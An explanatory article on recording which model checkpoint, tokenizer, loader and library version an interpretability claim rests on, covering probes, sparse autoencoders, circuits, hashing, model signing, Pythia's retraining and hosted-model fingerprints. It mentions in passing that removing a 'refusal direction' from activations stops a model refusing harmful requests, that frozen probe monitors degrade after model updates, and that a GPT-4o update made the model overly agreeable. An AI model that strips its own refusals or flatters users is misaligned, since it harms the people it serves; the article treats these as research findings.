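# Tying interpretability claims to model and dataset versions, and deciding when they no longer hold

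## What an interpretability claim says, and about which model

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internals. Its results are statements such as "this direction encodes refusal" or "these attention heads complete repeated sequences", and researchers establish each one on a particular network with particular data. But developers fine-tune networks (train them further), quantize them (store their numbers in fewer bits), replace them and withdraw them. Anyone relying on a result therefore has to know which network it came from and whether it also holds for the one now in use.

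Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a single direction to the internal numbers of Gemma-3-1B-it, a small open language model from Google, at layer 16 and the last token of each prompt. The direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.974. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shortening this result to "harmful intent is readable at layer 16 of Gemma-3" omits the model's size and variant, the token position, the method and the score.

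### The parts of the network

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, about a billion of them in this model. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during or at the end of training. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from a given prompt, so they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same.

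Between input and output lies a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma-3-1B. Each token has its own vector, here 1,152 numbers long, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the work of layer $k$ as two additions:

$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

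$H_k$ holds the residual-stream vectors of all tokens after layer $k$. The first addition comes from the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP's units are the model's neurons.

A direction is another vector of 1,152 numbers, $w$. Multiplying it with an activation $h$ entry by entry and summing the products gives the prompt's harmfulness score, $w \cdot h$.

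### What the claim depends on

| Ingredient | In the harmful-intent claim |
|---|---|
| Weights | Google's instruction-tuned checkpoint gemma-3-1b-it, loaded in a 16-bit number format |
| Tokenizer and prompt format | The model's own tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens); bare prompts without final punctuation |
| Layer and position | Output of layer 16, last token |
| Data for fitting | 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign ones from Alpaca-Cleaned, with 50 more of each to choose the layer |
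| Test data | 670 harmful prompts from three collections, 750 benign ones from two |
| Code | The procedure that fits the direction, its random seed, the convention for numbering layers |

Several of these seemingly minor details can change the results. A chat model normally receives a user's message inside a template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. When Llorente-Saguer added the template without changing the weights or prompts, the best layer moved from 16 to 15 and the AUC rose to 0.994. The share of harmful prompts caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% rose from 0.717 to 0.919, a much larger increase than the one in AUC.

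The direction a probe finds also depends on how activations are extracted across token positions. At layer 15 of the same model, using the last token's activation gives a direction with an AUC of about 0.99, and so does using the largest value of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens, but the two directions are 63° apart. The average angle across the four instruction-tuned models in the study was about 73°. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds the direction that separates the classes under one extraction method, which need not be the feature the model computes with. "The harm direction of Gemma-3-1B-it" is therefore an incomplete description, even when the weights are specified, because it leaves out the extraction method.

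The data used for fitting can produce a result on their own. Every harmful prompt in AdvBench ends with a full stop, and almost no Alpaca prompt does. On the uncleaned prompts, a classifier that looked only at the final punctuation mark reached an AUC above 0.99, higher than the probe's. If Llorente-Saguer had not stripped the punctuation, the probe could have scored very well by detecting full stops, so the cleaning step is as much a part of the claim as the dataset's name.

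Changing the test data or code shifts the numbers less, but still enough to matter. Averaged over the study's 12 models, the AUC was 0.992 on held-out prompts from the two collections used for fitting, and 0.961 when the harmful prompts came from HarmBench, which was not used for fitting. Two fitting procedures applied to the same activations differed by 0.007 in mean AUC and by 0.09 in the share of harmful prompts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

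### Probes, features and circuits

Most interpretability claims address one of three questions: whether a network encodes a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, or what algorithm connects the input to the behaviour. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these questions.

A probe tests whether a model encodes certain information, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the activations, and fits a small classifier to them. In the simplest version, the classifier's direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, scaled to length one. A good AUC on held-out prompts shows that the information is present and linearly readable, but not that the model uses it.

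Showing that a model uses a direction in its activations requires an intervention. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues removed what they called the refusal direction from a model's activations, and the model stopped refusing harmful requests. When they inserted the direction, the model refused harmless ones. Evidence from probes can differ greatly from evidence from interventions. Llorente-Saguer found that probes for harmful intent worked as well as before, to within 0.003 AUC, in model variants whose weights had been edited to delete the refusal direction.

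Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to an awkward fact about neurons, which is that a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathrm{SAE}(h) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} \approx h$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries to zero. Each nonzero entry is an active feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training reduces the reconstruction error, usually the squared distance between $h$ and $\mathrm{SAE}(h)$, while keeping the number of active features small. Each feature's label is a summary of the inputs that activate it.

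Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a feature's label is right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers checked a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it (sensitivity). It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, which ruled out a general "famous landmark" feature (specificity). When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge (steering).

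An SAE claim depends on a second network, the dictionary, as well as on the model. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the features are under rewording by replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. At the worst layer, the overlap was 0.27 for a GPT-2 dictionary and 0.55 for a Gemma 3 1B dictionary. Some of the change comes from the underlying model, which also changed its next-token prediction on 21% of such rewordings.

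A circuit is a subset of the model's components that is claimed to carry out a particular task. The best-known circuit completes repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred once and "Mrs" appears again, an attention head called an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". It uses the output of an earlier head, which attends to the preceding token so that each position also carries information about the token before it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how a head in the first layer can add its output to the residual stream, where a head in the second layer reads it.

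Researchers find such components largely by patching. They run the model on one prompt, overwrite a single component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measure how far the output moves. Having assembled a candidate circuit, they ablate everything else, for instance by overwriting it with average values, and ask how much of the behaviour survives. That is the circuit's faithfulness. With $m$ as the measure of task performance, a common form is

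$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit alone}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

so that 1 means the circuit on its own does as well as the whole model. The score depends on the prompts and on the method of ablation, and both therefore belong to the claim. Readers should also know that the word has a second use: Ladner and Althoff call an SAE faithful when its output stays close to the activation it replaces, which is a matter of reconstruction error.

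### One model, or models in general

"Gemma-3-1B-it has a direction for harmful intent" is a claim about one model, while "language models have a direction for harmful intent" is a generalisation. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows terms from psychology for this difference, calling work that describes an individual case idiographic and work that looks for generalisations nomothetic. Trott thinks interpretability mostly aims at generalisations, though it has to study particular models.

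Trott defines a model instance as a system with some architecture $A$, initialised with some parameter set $\theta$ and trained on some dataset $D$. Here $\theta$ means the parameters at the start of training, not the finished weights. This definition suits Trott's purpose, because architecture, starting parameters and data are the causes that might lead two models to develop the same mechanism. It is too coarse for tying a claim to a version, because one training run, with a single $A$, $\theta$ and $D$, can produce many checkpoints (Trott's experiment used 16 from each run), and a probe or circuit belongs to one of them. A claim about one model therefore depends on its finished weights.

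General theories and claims about a single checkpoint can need different levels of detail. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that most circuit analysis studies a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and they give "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" as an example of description at the wrong level. They are surely right about general theories, because nothing in training forces a function into the same numbered neuron from one run to the next. But a reader who wants to check a claim about one checkpoint needs exactly this level of detail.

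The two kinds also fail differently. A claim about one model fails if the measurement on those weights does not repeat, or if it repeats for a trivial reason such as full stops. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which single neurons seemed to encode simple concepts. They seemed to do so because of the geometry of the activations and because the researchers had inspected only narrow datasets. The claim was therefore wrong from the start, and a result from a different model could not have shown that.

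A general claim can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is correct. One such claim is that a harmful-intent direction fitted on a base model, before instruction tuning, also works on the tuned version. This held in three of the four model families Llorente-Saguer tested, with a loss of at most 0.010 AUC. It did not hold in Gemma-3, where the base model's direction scored 0.922 on the tuned model, compared with 0.979 for the tuned model's own direction. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts and the tuned model's own direction caught 75.1%. The general claim needs an exception, and possibly an explanation that nobody yet has, but the base model's direction still works on the base model.

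How much this matters depends on how similar models are. In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Olah and colleagues considered the possibility that most mechanisms do not recur from one network to the next. Researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Automated tools might reduce the problem by repeating the whole analysis on each new model. Trott grants this but replies that researchers would still want a theory of when two models are alike. Repeating the analysis may be more useful than such a theory to someone who has to decide this week whether last month's probe is still usable.

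The same reasoning applies to two versions of what people loosely call one model. A true finding about checkpoint A stays true of A, but applying it to checkpoint B may no longer be justified. This matters in practice because operators who use probes as safety monitors commonly leave the probe frozen while the underlying model changes, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) points out.

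*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) fitted a probe to a base model and then trained the model further by reinforcement learning on a coding task. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The 0.864 figure still holds for the base model, but the frozen probe is a poor guide to the later one. Nearly half of the drop remained even with refitting, so something besides the probe's fit had also changed, although the paper warns against dividing the drop neatly between a rotated direction and lost information.

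Comparisons like this one are possible only if A can still be found. Llorente-Saguer lists all 12 models by their names on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, but gives no revisions, which would identify the version of each model's repository that was used.

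## Identifying the weights: names, revisions and hashes

A model's name on Hugging Face points to whatever files its owner currently keeps there. Someone who downloads gemma-3-1b-it next year may get different weights from the ones Llorente-Saguer studied, and couldn't tell from the name. Software engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Security advisories list the affected versions of a program, and firmware auditors cite a hash of the exact file.

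In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) want the same discipline for claims about AI systems. They focus on safety evaluations, mostly of models behind a company's interface, but their definitions apply just as well to a probe or a circuit.

### Bound and unbound claims

An identifier is whatever a paper uses to point at a system, such as a name, a version number or a hash. Ristea and Mavroudis define a resolution as a mapping from identifiers to system configurations:

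$$r: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$$

The symbol $\bot$ covers identifiers that lead nowhere, for instance because the owner has deleted the repository. The result can depend on the circumstances $c$ in which someone looks the identifier up, such as the date or the country, and they then write $r(i;c)$. A resolution is stable for the identifier $i$ over a context $C$ if every lookup within $C$ leads to the same configuration $s$:

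$$\mathrm{stable}(r,i,C) \iff \text{there is an } s \text{ such that } r(i;c)=s \text{ for all } c \in C$$

The context is the range of times, places and users the author intends the claim to cover. The same identifier can be stable over a week but not over a year.

A claim is bound if $\mathrm{stable}(r,i,C)$ holds and $r(i) \neq \bot$, and unbound otherwise. The second condition rules out identifiers that never resolve, which would satisfy the first.

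An unbound claim can still be true. Ristea and Mavroudis split "system $i$ has property $P$" into two assertions, that somebody examined a configuration and found $P$, and that later users of $i$ reach that same configuration. The first can be true when the second is false. This causes trouble when a second team tries to repeat the result and gets a different number. If the claim is bound, either the original was wrong or the two teams measured differently. If it is unbound, the model may also have changed, and the second team cannot rule that out.

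Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable when an identifier leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, and they judge whether a difference is material by its effect on the evaluated behaviour. That standard is sensible for a test of how often a model refuses, but too loose for a claim about the model's internals, such as one about neuron 347, because two sets of weights can give the same answer to every prompt and still have different neurons in position 347.

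### What each kind of identifier guarantees

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, the usual version-control system for software. There are several ways to refer to the contents of a Git repository, and they differ a good deal in what keeps them pointing to the same contents.

| Identifier | What keeps it fixed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The owner's habits | The owner puts other weights under the same name |
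| Branch, such as `main` | Nothing; Git moves a branch along with each new commit | Any upload changes what it points to |
| Tag, such as `v1.0` | Convention | The owner can move or delete it |
| Commit hash | Git computes it from the stored content | The owner can delete the repository, and the hash then leads nowhere |
| Content hash of a file | Anyone can recompute it from the bytes | It does not locate the file, and any re-save changes it |

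A download by name still works after the owner replaces the weights, so the user doesn't notice the change, but a download by commit hash stops with an error if the commit disappears.

A careful paper gives both a commit hash and a content hash of the weights. Readers can use the repository name and commit hash to find the weights. If the owner later deletes the repository, readers can use the content hash to recognise a copy that someone else has kept. They can also use it to avoid mistaking a new commit for new weights, since correcting a spelling mistake in the repository's description changes the commit hash but not the weights.

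Dated names of hosted models do not work like commits, because the backend behind a name can vary. Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis counted at least 37 backend fingerprints for each dated OpenAI name they queried.

### Pinning a revision

Hugging Face's loading functions take a `revision` argument, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. The default is the `main` branch. Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems, has a check called *B615* that flags downloads that give no revision, `main` or a version tag. The check is meant to guard against an attacker who takes over a repository and puts malicious files under a familiar tag. An interpretability researcher is more likely to be affected by an honest update from the owner, but giving the commit hash protects against both.

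The tokenizer needs its own pin. The example code in EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the description page of a small open model, loads the model and the tokenizer in separate calls and passes `revision="step3000"` to each. If a user omits the revision from the tokenizer call, the tokenizer comes from `main`. This is harmless with Pythia, whose models all share one tokenizer, but could cause problems with a model whose owner has added tokens since the pinned revision. The example still doesn't meet Bandit's standard, because `step3000` is a branch.

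A large model's weights are split across many files, which could come from different commits. In a question on Hugging Face's forum, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a user says that if the owner updated a branch halfway through a download, the result would be a mix of old and new files. As that user reads the code, the library guards against this by looking up the branch's current commit at the start and using it for the files that follow. The commit to record is the one the library looked up, even if the download requested `main`.

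### Hashing the weight files

After the download, the researcher computes a SHA-256 hash of each weight file. A standard command-line tool does this in seconds to minutes, depending on the size of the model. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library loads weights in the newer safetensors format if the repository has them and otherwise falls back on the older PyTorch format. Many repositories hold both, so the record should have the hash of the file that the program loaded.

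A split model has no single file to hash. Hugging Face's saving function splits any checkpoint above 50 GB into several files, called shards, and writes an index that maps each parameter to its shard. One simple way to get a single identifier is to hash each file, list the file names with their hashes in alphabetical order, and hash the list:

$$h_j = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{file}_j), \qquad H = \mathrm{SHA256}(n_1 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, n_2 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, n_k \,\|\, h_k)$$

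Here $n_j$ is the name of file $j$ and $\|$ means joining the strings end to end. Editing any file, omitting a shard or swapping two names changes $H$. The separate $h_j$ are also worth keeping, because a reader can use them to find which file differs.

### Signing a model

A list of hashes is only as trustworthy as the place where the reader found it, because someone who can replace the weights in a repository can usually replace the hashes listed beside them. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that users of public model hubs cannot tell whether an uploaded model matches what came out of training, and cannot trace it to its creator.

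A publisher can sign a model with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out a format for this. A program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the whole manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model files unchanged. To verify the model, a user's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. Publishers can use their own keys or certificates, or they can use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity such as an email address, so the publisher doesn't have to manage a long-lived key.

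NVIDIA signs each version of its models in this way, which lets users verify weights, configuration and tokenizer together. IBM has done the same for some of its Granite models. According to IBM's *Signature verification*, the user downloads the large files in full, checks that nothing in the folder has been added, removed or edited, and then runs one command with the signature file and IBM's signing identity. The command has to skip Git's own files, which IBM did not sign.

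A signature proves who vouched for the signed files, but not how the publisher trained the model, unless one of those files includes that information. Dedicated fields for the training data, model version and hardware were still planned when Maruseac and colleagues published the format in June 2025. For research on open models, a commit hash and a few content hashes are usually enough. Signing becomes more useful when weights pass between several parties, or when an auditor has to show that the examined model is the one a company released. A researcher could also sign a folder containing both the weights and the fitted probe, which would tie the probe to those weights.

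### Tokenizer, configuration, precision and library versions

Identical weight files do not guarantee identical inputs to the network. The tokenizer's files fix the vocabulary, but the library code that applies them can change between versions. Years ago, version 4 of Hugging Face's Transformers library switched the default tokenizer from a Python implementation to one in Rust. Hugging Face's *Migrating from previous packages* warned that the two treated text beyond the length limit differently. The library's version therefore belongs in the record alongside the tokenizer's revision.

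Another setting controls whether a beginning-of-sequence token is added to the text. TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and editing activations, adds one by default. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, it does so even for models that were not trained with such a token, unless the model's own settings differ. The library adds the token because attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, and the model then loses information about the token there. The extra token moves every other token one place to the right, so "position 5" in a claim refers to a different token depending on this setting, and the activations differ as well.

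The configuration file gives the number of layers and heads and similar details that the program needs to build the network from its weights. It sits in the same repository, so the commit already covers it. A record should add any settings that the researcher changed when loading the model, most commonly numerical precision. Llorente-Saguer ran the Gemma model in a 16-bit format, while TransformerLens's older loader converts models to 32 bits by default. A quantized model counts as a new set of weights with its own hash.

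### The Pythia suite: one name, two trainings

Pythia, a family of open language models, shows what can happen without such a record. The research group EleutherAI built it largely for interpretability. It comes in eight sizes, each with two variants trained on slightly different data, and each model has 154 checkpoints.

In an appendix, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes two changes made after the first release, one of which was renaming the models on 20 January 2023. The old names counted only some of the parameters and the new ones counted all of them, so "Pythia-19M" became "Pythia-70M" and "Pythia-13B" became "Pythia-12B". Having two names for one model is a nuisance, but it does not mislead anyone who has the conversion table. According to a copy of EleutherAI's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the group also replaced a model that a typing error had made smaller than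 intended with one of the right size.

On 31 March 2023 the group overwrote the public models with retrained ones. The names stayed the same and the weights under them changed. The appendix lists the differences:

- The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models had processed 4 million tokens per training step, and now processed 2 million like the rest.
- The learning rate of the 6.9B and 12B models had fallen to zero by the end of training, and now fell to a tenth of its peak, as in the smaller models.
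- The new runs used Flash Attention, a faster routine for computing attention.
- The group saved additional checkpoints from the first 512 steps.

According to EleutherAI's notes, the new 1B model also used a different 16-bit number format, because sudden jumps in the training loss had ruined the model in the first format.

The researchers did not expect these changes to matter much for their findings, and they confirmed this by repeating all their analyses on the new models. The model cards also report no difference in benchmark scores. These results are good evidence for claims about how well Pythia performs, but not for the claim that neuron 12 of layer 3 has the same function in both versions, because the second version comes from a separate training run. Even the 70M and 2.8B models, whose batch size and learning rate did not change, were retrained with a different attention routine.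 Small rounding differences in each step add up over 143,000 steps, so the final weights are unlikely to match.

A paper from February 2023 that reports a circuit "in Pythia-1B" therefore describes weights that the name no longer points to. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the claim is unbound over any period that includes 31 March. A reader can often tell from the paper's date which weights it means, and EleutherAI kept the first version under new names. The history of the description file in EleutherAI's *pythia-1b-v0* (2023) goes back to 9 February, before the switch, so the old commits appear to have moved with the old weights. If a paper from that February gave a commit hash, a reader could still trace the weights, but would have to look in a repository with a different name.

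The models' descriptions were updated later than their weights. An early model card for the new Pythia-1B, still viewable on Hugging Face at its original commit, has a table listing the old batch size of 4 million tokens for three of the models, but the same card also gives 2 million for all of them. The current cards have the corrected table. Someone who copies training details from a model card should therefore record the card's commit.

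The group announced that it would use semantic versioning for later fixes, with numbers such as 1.4.2 in which the position of the changed digit shows how serious the change is. This would have helped in March 2023, though a version number is reliable only if its owner does not reuse it.

### When the hash changes and the model does not

A model's content hashes can change even when its weights have not. If someone loads a 60 GB model and saves it again with a lower limit on file size, the program writes the same numbers into more files, and every hash changes. Converting a checkpoint from the older PyTorch format to safetensors also changes the hashes.

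Weight files can also hold things that are not weights. Hugging Face counts 95.6 million numbers in the files of EleutherAI's Pythia-70M, yet the model card gives 70,426,624 parameters. The gap of about 25.2 million is just what six layers would need to store one $2{,}048 \times 2{,}048$ table each:

$$70{,}426{,}624 + 6 \times 2{,}048^2 = 95{,}592{,}448$$

Pythia reads up to 2,048 tokens, so these tables are almost certainly the masks that stop each token from attending to later ones. Training does not change them, and a program can rebuild them instantly. If a version of the library leaves them out when saving, the file will be smaller and have a different hash, but the model will be exactly the same.

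Converting weights to a wider number format is also harmless. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores $\pi$ as 3.140625, which is 4049 in hexadecimal. The 32-bit format stores that same value as 40490000, and every other bfloat16 number converts the same way, by adding zeros. The file doubles in size and its hash changes, but each weight keeps its value. Converting from 32 bits to 16 loses digits. Converting between two 16-bit formats can too, because bfloat16 has a larger range than float16 but keeps fewer digits.

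The widened model computes the same function only if the program does its arithmetic the same way. If the program also multiplies and adds in 32 bits, it rounds less at every step, and the activations differ slightly from those of the 16-bit run.

Researchers can avoid most of these false alarms by hashing the values instead of the files. A program sorts the parameters by name, leaves out masks and other tables that it can rebuild, converts each number to 32 bits, and hashes the names, shapes and numbers in that order. Two checkpoints with equal value hashes hold the same weights, even if their files are packed differently. File hashes are still useful because they need no special code and every signing tool uses them.

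### The same function with different neurons

A change of weights can also leave the function intact and still make an interpretability claim wrong. Take an MLP with one hidden layer,

$$y = W_2\, s(W_1 x)$$

where $s$ acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace $W_1$ with $P W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 P^{T}$. Because $s$ treats every neuron alike, reordering before or after it makes no difference, so $s(Pz) = P\,s(z)$. And because $P^{T}P$ is the identity matrix,

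$$W_2 P^{T} s(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^{T} P\, s(W_1 x) = W_2\, s(W_1 x) = y$$

Small numbers make this concrete. Let $s$ replace negative values with zero, and let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden neurons take the values 3, 1 and 2, and the output is $2\cdot3 - 1\cdot1 + 3\cdot2 = 11$. Swapping neurons 1 and 3 changes the hidden values to 2, 1 and 3 and the output weights to 3, −1 and 2, but the output is still $3\cdot2 - 1\cdot1 + 2\cdot3 = 11$. The claim that neuron 1 copies the first input when that input is positive was true of the original network. In the reordered one, neuron 3 does the copying, and neuron 1 computes how much the first input exceeds the second.

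Apart from tiny rounding differences, the swap leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so testing them won't detect it. But every claim that identifies one of the moved neurons by its number is now wrong. A layer of Pythia-70M has 2,048 hidden neurons, and the number of ways to order them has 5,895 digits. Attention heads can also be reordered without changing the model's outputs, because the layer adds up what the heads produce.

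Other claims about the same network still hold. The MLP adds the same vector to the residual stream as before, so a probe on the residual stream gives the same score for every prompt. Anyone who knows $P$ can also correct the neuron claim by translating the neuron numbers.

Directions in the residual stream are vulnerable to a different change, rotation. Some models normalise the stream only by rescaling its length before each layer. In these models, one can absorb the learned scaling factors into the neighbouring matrices, then rotate the whole stream by a matrix $Q$ and adjust every matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match. The outputs stay the same, but an activation $h$ becomes $Qh$, so the old probe $w$ computes $w \cdot Qh$, which is generally not $w \cdot h$. The rotated probe $Qw$ restores the old score, since $Qw \cdot Qh = w \cdot h$.

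Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and there is no reason for it to shuffle neurons, so an ordinary update will seldom produce a clean permutation. But an engineer who merges, prunes or converts models may reorder or transform components for convenience, and consider the job done once the outputs match. For claims about neurons or directions, the hash is a better guide than the outputs because it will have changed, and someone should find out why.

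### The same files with different activations

The reverse problem is more common, and TransformerLens users regularly encounter it. Two researchers can load identical files with the library and read different activations, because its older loader changes the weights before use. This is meant to make the model easier to analyse without changing its predictions. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes four such changes, all on by default.

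**Folding the normalisation.** Many models pass the residual stream through LayerNorm before each block reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the size of what remains, multiplies by learned factors $w_{\mathrm{ln}}$ and adds a learned vector $b_{\mathrm{ln}}$. A matrix $W$ with bias $b$ follows. The loader merges the learned parts into that matrix:

$$W_{\mathrm{eff}} = \mathrm{diag}(w_{\mathrm{ln}})\,W, \qquad b_{\mathrm{eff}} = b + b_{\mathrm{ln}} W$$

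The matrix's output is unchanged, but the vector between the normalisation and the matrix differs because it no longer includes $w_{\mathrm{ln}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{ln}}$.

**Centring what the model writes.** Every block that reads the residual stream subtracts the mean first, so the mean never has any effect. The loader removes it at the source by adjusting all the weights that write to the stream. An activation of (3, 1, 2), whose mean is 2, turns into (1, −1, 0). For a probe with direction $w$ this matters:

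$$w \cdot h_{\mathrm{centred}} = w \cdot h - \mathrm{mean}(h) \sum_i w_i$$

With $w = (1, 0, 0)$ the score drops from 3 to 1. A monitor that raises an alarm above 2 would no longer go off, even though the model and prompt are the same. This step has to be skipped for models with RMSNorm, which does not subtract a mean.

The loader centres the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token, by shifting them to have a mean of zero. This changes the reported logits but not the reported probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities the same.

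In some models, every attention head has a value bias that adds a constant vector to its output, whatever the prompt. The loader collects these constants into a single bias for the layer. Setting a head's output to zero therefore removes its constant in the raw model but not in the processed one, so two researchers could ablate the same head of the same checkpoint and measure different effects. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero avoids this discrepancy, because the average includes the constant.

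Version 3 of TransformerLens reversed the default, so its new loader keeps the raw weights and users must turn on a compatibility mode to get the old behaviour. The migration guide presents this as the biggest behavioural change in the release. Someone who follows the current quick start will read raw activations, while someone on Python 3.8 or 3.9, for which the installation notes still prescribe version 2, will read processed ones unless they turn the processing off.

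TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for direct logit attribution, a method that divides the model's output scores (logits) among its components, because raw weights give wrong attributions there. It recommends raw weights for work that must match the Hugging Face version's logits. A paper should give the loader, its settings and the library's version, because "loaded with TransformerLens" now has two meanings.

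All four steps leave the predictions unchanged in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can introduce small errors. The effect is largest in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router network picks a few sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to a different one. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the logits had a typical spread of about 0.002 in half-precision tests on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, and advises users to skip the weight processing.

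Switching to a different attention routine has the same kind of effect without changing any weights. Flash Attention and the plain version compute the same formula but add the terms in a different order, which affects the result in limited precision. In the float16 format, the neighbours of 2,048 are 2,047 and 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, even if done twice, but adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Such differences are usually too small to change the output of a probe with a clear margin, but they can change whether a feature at its threshold counts as active. Fast routines also avoid storing the full table of attention weights, so a researcher who studies where a head attends normally has to switch to a slower routine, and the record should mention the switch.

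Sparse autoencoders have all of these dependencies too. A dictionary trained on centred activations needs input vectors whose entries average to zero. If a later user feeds it raw activations, the input to feature $j$ shifts by $\mathrm{mean}(h)$ times the sum of row $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and this shift alone will switch some features on or off. A high reconstruction error then looks like a change in the model, even though only the loader has changed.

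A usable record for a dictionary needs the hash of the dictionary file, because feature numbers are as arbitrary as neuron numbers. Reordering the features changes their numbers but not the reconstruction. For the model, the record needs the commit, the layer and exact point where activations are read, the precision, the first-token setting and the weight processing. It should also name the text on which the dictionary was trained. TransformerLens dropped its built-in support for sparse autoencoders in version 2.0, when its maintainers began moving those functions to a separate library, SAELens, so a result about a feature can depend on the versions of both libraries.

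## Models that outsiders cannot inspect: hosted, updated and retired

Researchers can keep such records only for models whose files they can download. Many of the most capable models run on a company's own servers. Outsiders send text to a model identified by a public name, such as `gpt-4o`, and get text back, but they cannot hash its weights. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the service assembles a configuration for each request. This includes the weights, hidden instructions called system prompts, document retrieval, misuse filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. The company can change any of these without changing the model's public name.

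In April 2025, OpenAI released a training update that made GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with users, then rolled the update back within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. A researcher who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier could not know whether the results still applied.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the versioning problem. Providers could ease it by offering exact versions and keeping them available, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that guarantees this. They add that an outsider cannot separate the language model's contribution from that of the software around it. If a hosted system refuses a request, the refusal may come from a filter that reads the model's output, in which case no direction in the activations will explain it. Michaelov and colleagues conclude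 that closed models cannot support mechanistic interpretability (the study of activations and circuits) at all, because outsiders receive only text.

### OpenAI's system fingerprints

OpenAI's older chat interface returns a short code called `system_fingerprint` with each response. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the code as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings. Ristea and Mavroudis found no provider that offered more detailed information about a hosted model's version, so they tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference.

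The study collected 69,600 fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests with one fixed prompt, a fixed seed and a temperature of 0, the setting that makes sampling as predictable as possible. All requests came from the same US account and internet address. Only the time varied on the user's side, so any variation in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

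| Requested name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
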